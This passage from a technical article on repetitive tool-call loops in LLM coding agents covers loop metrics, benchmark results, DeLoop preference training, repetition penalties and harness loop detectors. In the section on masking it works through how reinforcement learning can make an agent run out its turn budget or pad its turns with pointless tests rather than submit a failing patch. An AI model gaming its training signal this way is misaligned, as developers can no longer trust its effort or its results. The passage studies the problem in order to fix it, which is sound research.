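where $\kappa$ removes differences in spacing and argument order. Step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$, and the results have to match byte for byte. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action, so a single redundant directory listing is enough for a run to count.

In one example, an agent counts groups of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times and gets the same coordinates each time, because it never marked that server as visited. The second and third searches are looping actions.

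The rule is harder to apply to a coding agent:

| What the agent does | What comes back | Loop under the rule? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a build that is still running | The same "compiling" message | Yes | Possibly, if it can only wait |
| Reruns a test after an edit | The same failure | Yes | Yes, it learns that the edit didn't work |
| Reruns a test without an edit | The same failure with a different running time | No | No |
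| Rewords a search | The same files | No | Probably not |
| Writes another unit test for working code | A new pass | No | Probably not |

Comparing outputs can miss new information when the code has changed but the text hasn't, and it can count differences in the text that carry no information. A developer could reduce both errors by restarting the comparison after every edit and removing running times from the output. In the last case, the needless checking that Song and colleagues observed, every call is new, so a low loop rate doesn't show that an agent stops when it should.

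Broadening the rule to cover near-duplicate calls, such as the same search with a slightly different argument, has its own risks. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, about three quarters of tasks contained such calls, and the agent failed less often on those tasks than on the others.

### Loops in released models

The main benchmark, CodeGym, turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls, with at most 30 turns. Each model ran both with its full history and, separately, with a harness that summarised older text whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens.

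| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |

Summarising makes loops more common in the Qwen models partly because it removes the record of what the agent has done. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B repeated its most recent completed call 3.3% of the time when the call and its result were in the context, and 48.8% of the time when they weren't. But the record doesn't always prevent a repeat. In about a quarter of runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in the context word for word.

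Coding agents usually get 65,000 tokens or more in training, far above the 4,096-token limit, so the full-history figures are more relevant to them. The effect could still appear in harnesses that delete old tool results.

Looping runs fail more often. With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. Hard tasks could lead to both looping and failure, so this doesn't show that loops cause failure. With the full history, repeated calls that returned a new result were even more strongly associated with failure than exact loops were.

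Chen and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't tell whether reinforcement learning, or any other training choice, made looping more or less common. Overlong filtering is unlikely to explain the loops in Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024, the year before *DAPO* described the method. To find a cause, a developer would need to measure loop rates at checkpoints throughout training.

### How masking can favour loops

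Golubev and colleagues object that masking removes the negative examples of looping. Masking can also make looping the better choice for an agent whose attempt has gone wrong.

Suppose that other rollouts solve the task 40% of the time, so the group baseline is 0.40, and this agent's patch has only a 5% chance of passing. If it submits, its expected advantage is

$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times (-0.40) = -0.35$$

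If it continues, it has a 95% chance of hitting the cap, a 2% chance of submitting a working patch and a 3% chance of submitting a broken one. With masking, its expected advantage is

$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.03 \times (-0.40) = 0$$

Using up the budget is therefore better than making an honest submission that fails. If cut-off rollouts score zero instead, continuing has an expected advantage of −0.38, which is slightly worse than submitting.

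On easy tasks, masking can discourage even a fairly good submission. If other rollouts solve a task 80% of the time, the agent would do better to run into the cap than to submit a patch with a 60% chance of passing.

Training never directly rewards the loop, because the masked rollout doesn't affect the update. But training does make submitting less likely in such situations, which makes other actions more likely because the probabilities must sum to one. A model that already tends to repeat a command when stuck may then repeat it more. It could equally learn to fill its remaining turns with new but pointless tests.

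#### Evidence on the prediction

The closest evidence comes from *rStar2-Agent* (2025), the report on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning agent. The report found that the share of overlong rollouts rose with overlong filtering. It suggests that many of these rollouts were repetitive and that the model received no signal to correct them. Going back to a negative reward for truncated rollouts helped reduce repetition.

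*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) varied how much it masked cut-off responses when training a coding model. With more masking, responses grew faster and settled closer to the length limit. A conditional mask, which keeps repetitive cut-off responses in the loss so that training can still penalise them, gave the highest final performance and more stable training than full masking or none. But longer responses aren't necessarily loops, and Liu and colleagues found that filtering reduced the share of overlong maths responses that were repetitive.

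Some developers deliberately mask loops. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes rollouts that exceed a turn or length limit because they make training unstable, and notes that repetitive output usually causes the excessive length. The excluded rollouts are thus similar to those *rStar2-Agent* keeps as negative examples.

To test this directly, a developer could train the same model twice with identical tasks and caps, masking cut-off rollouts in one run and scoring them as zero in the other. At regular intervals, the developer would restore a fixed set of sandboxes in which an attempt had gone wrong and record what each model did next. If the prediction is right, the model trained with masking should submit less often and repeat itself more. The difference should be largest on tasks that other rollouts usually solve, and small on tasks that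 no rollout solves, because every advantage there is zero under both treatments.

#### Loops that never appear in training

Scoring loops as failures works only if training rollouts contain them. In *Athanor* (2026), a system in which AI agents run training experiments, one agent examined a model's cut-off answers. The model had used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. On maths problems, 9% of the cut-off answers were loops, compared with 82% on logic puzzles and 94% on coding problems.

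GRPO didn't fix the looping, because its training rollouts were generated by sampling and rarely looped. The agent changed the setup to generate a quarter of the rollouts greedily. A looping answer would then have a negative advantage whenever a sampled answer to the same problem scored higher.

These loops were in written text, and tool loops may not depend on greedy decoding in the same way. When Chen and colleagues switched Qwen3-8B from greedy decoding to sampling, its loop rate on CodeGym rose slightly to 63.3%.

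### Training a model on its own loops

Chen and colleagues turn loops into training examples without using task rewards. When an agent repeats a call and later does something else, they pair the two actions. The looping action $y^-$ is the bad example, and the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call is the good example $y^+$. In the server example, the repeated search is $y^-$ and marking the server as visited is $y^+$.

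They train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another in the same context $x$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the good action becomes more likely relative to the bad one. The context is the history just before the loop, so an attempt that failed can still provide useful pairs. About 83% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

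They compared this method with several others on 300 CodeGym tasks with summarised history:

| Method | Loop rate | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Reminder when the model is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Repetition penalty during decoding | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |
| Blocking exact repeats | 46.7%, including blocked calls | 25.3% | 14.7 |
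| GRPO with one loop reward per rollout | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |
| GRPO with a penalty for each looping step | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The two GRPO rows suggest that scoring cut-off rollouts as zero has limited effect. Penalizing the looping steps themselves worked much better than giving one reward for the whole rollout.

DeLoop removed most of the loops, but Qwen3-8B's success rate barely changed, so loops were probably not the main reason the model failed. Larger models gained more, with success rising from 45.1% to 52.3% on Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% on Qwen3-32B. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3-8B's average number of unproductive duplicate calls fell from 16.6 to 6.9 per task.

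#### Fewer loops or less work?

An agent can avoid loops by stopping early. Chen and colleagues put Qwen3-8B back at points where it had looped. The trained model repeated the call less often, but it was no more likely to take the later action that had broken the loop. Instead, it submitted an answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

With the default settings, the trained agent doesn't seem to have answered prematurely. On the 164 tasks that it answered within four steps on average, it had the same 30.1% success rate as the original model, which took 13 steps. Looping also fell in attempts of similar length, so shorter attempts don't explain the whole improvement.

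With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3%. Selecting by loop rate alone would have favored this worse agent.

Training also suppressed some useful repeats. When an earlier repeat had returned something new, Qwen3-8B tried the call again in 51.7% of samples before training and 36.1% after. A coding agent trained this way might check a slow build less often or skip a test after an edit.

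### Penalties for repetitive text

*Kimi k1.5* ends a response when it detects repeated sequences and notes that such responses "can be assigned additional penalties", but it does not give the detection threshold or the size of the penalty. Its account covers written text, not tool calls. A similar rule could stop an agent that is writing a long test file with many similar cases. Masking the rollouts stopped this way would create the same incentive as masking rollouts that reach a cap.

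Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, adjust some penalties for the number of turns. Their agent uses visual tools for tasks such as reading maps. If the agent writes the same sentence at least ten times in a rollout of $T$ turns, the penalty is

$$1.5 \times \frac{2}{T}$$

This spares agents that reuse a phrase over many turns, but it also reduces the penalty for an endless loop. The penalty for writing the same sentence once per turn is 0.30 after 10 turns and only 0.06 after 50.

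Another of their rules subtracts 2.0 when a span of at least four words appears ten times, regardless of the number of turns. This could penalize the endless loop, but also an agent that runs the same test command after each of ten edits. The penalty is as large as the whole reward for a correct and properly formatted answer.

Useful text can be repetitive, even in maths. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason more concisely, tested an extra penalty for repeated three-token sequences. Responses became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5%, 8% and 9% on three maths benchmarks. The paper suggests the penalty was too strong. *rStar2-Agent* tried using fewer correct rollouts that contained repetition, but found it hard to separate bad repetition from legitimate reasoning.

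A decoding penalty instead makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This can damage tool calls, which often use JSON, because JSON repeats the same brackets and quotation marks. In one setting in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026), only 23% of JSON outputs were valid with the standard penalty. Normalising the token probabilities first restored this to 97%, the same as without a penalty, but suppressed repetition less at the same setting.

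Golubev and colleagues switch off decoding penalties when they generate training rollouts, because changing the sampling makes the importance weights inaccurate. When a software upgrade accidentally turned on two sampling filters, performance fell after 5 to 10 training iterations and recovered once they removed the filters.

### Loop detection in the harness

A harness can detect loops without changing the model. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) records the tool name and arguments of its last 20 calls. If a call keeps recurring, the harness first warns the model and then asks the user whether to allow it. The check catches loops within three repetitions, but it ignores the results of the calls, so it can't distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that reruns its tests after every edit. A user can approve the useful call, but there is usually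 no user available during training.

According to Chen and colleagues, the open-source coding agent OpenHands has a rule that flags the agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. The rule does not flag an agent that reruns a test and gets different results. A separate rule is needed to catch an agent that alternates between two useless commands.

When the model repeats a call, the blocker in the paper's own experiments returns the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. In a coding task, that result could be wrong because the code may have changed since the first call. The blocker also didn't make Qwen3-8B less likely to propose repeated calls, which it did in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it.

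Reminders work better in some settings than in others. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates genetic data analysis with open models, a reminder to write a summary stopped 12 of 14 loops. The model kept calling tools because it failed to detect that it had finished, so it only needed to be told to wrap up. A reminder made no clear difference on CodeGym, where a looping agent often still had work to do.

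The harness can also cause endless loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes loops that can run forever because no effective limit covers the path from a tool's result back to the next call. For example, two agents might hand a task back and forth. A cap on the whole rollout would stop them, but a turn cap on each agent would not, because the count restarts with each handover.
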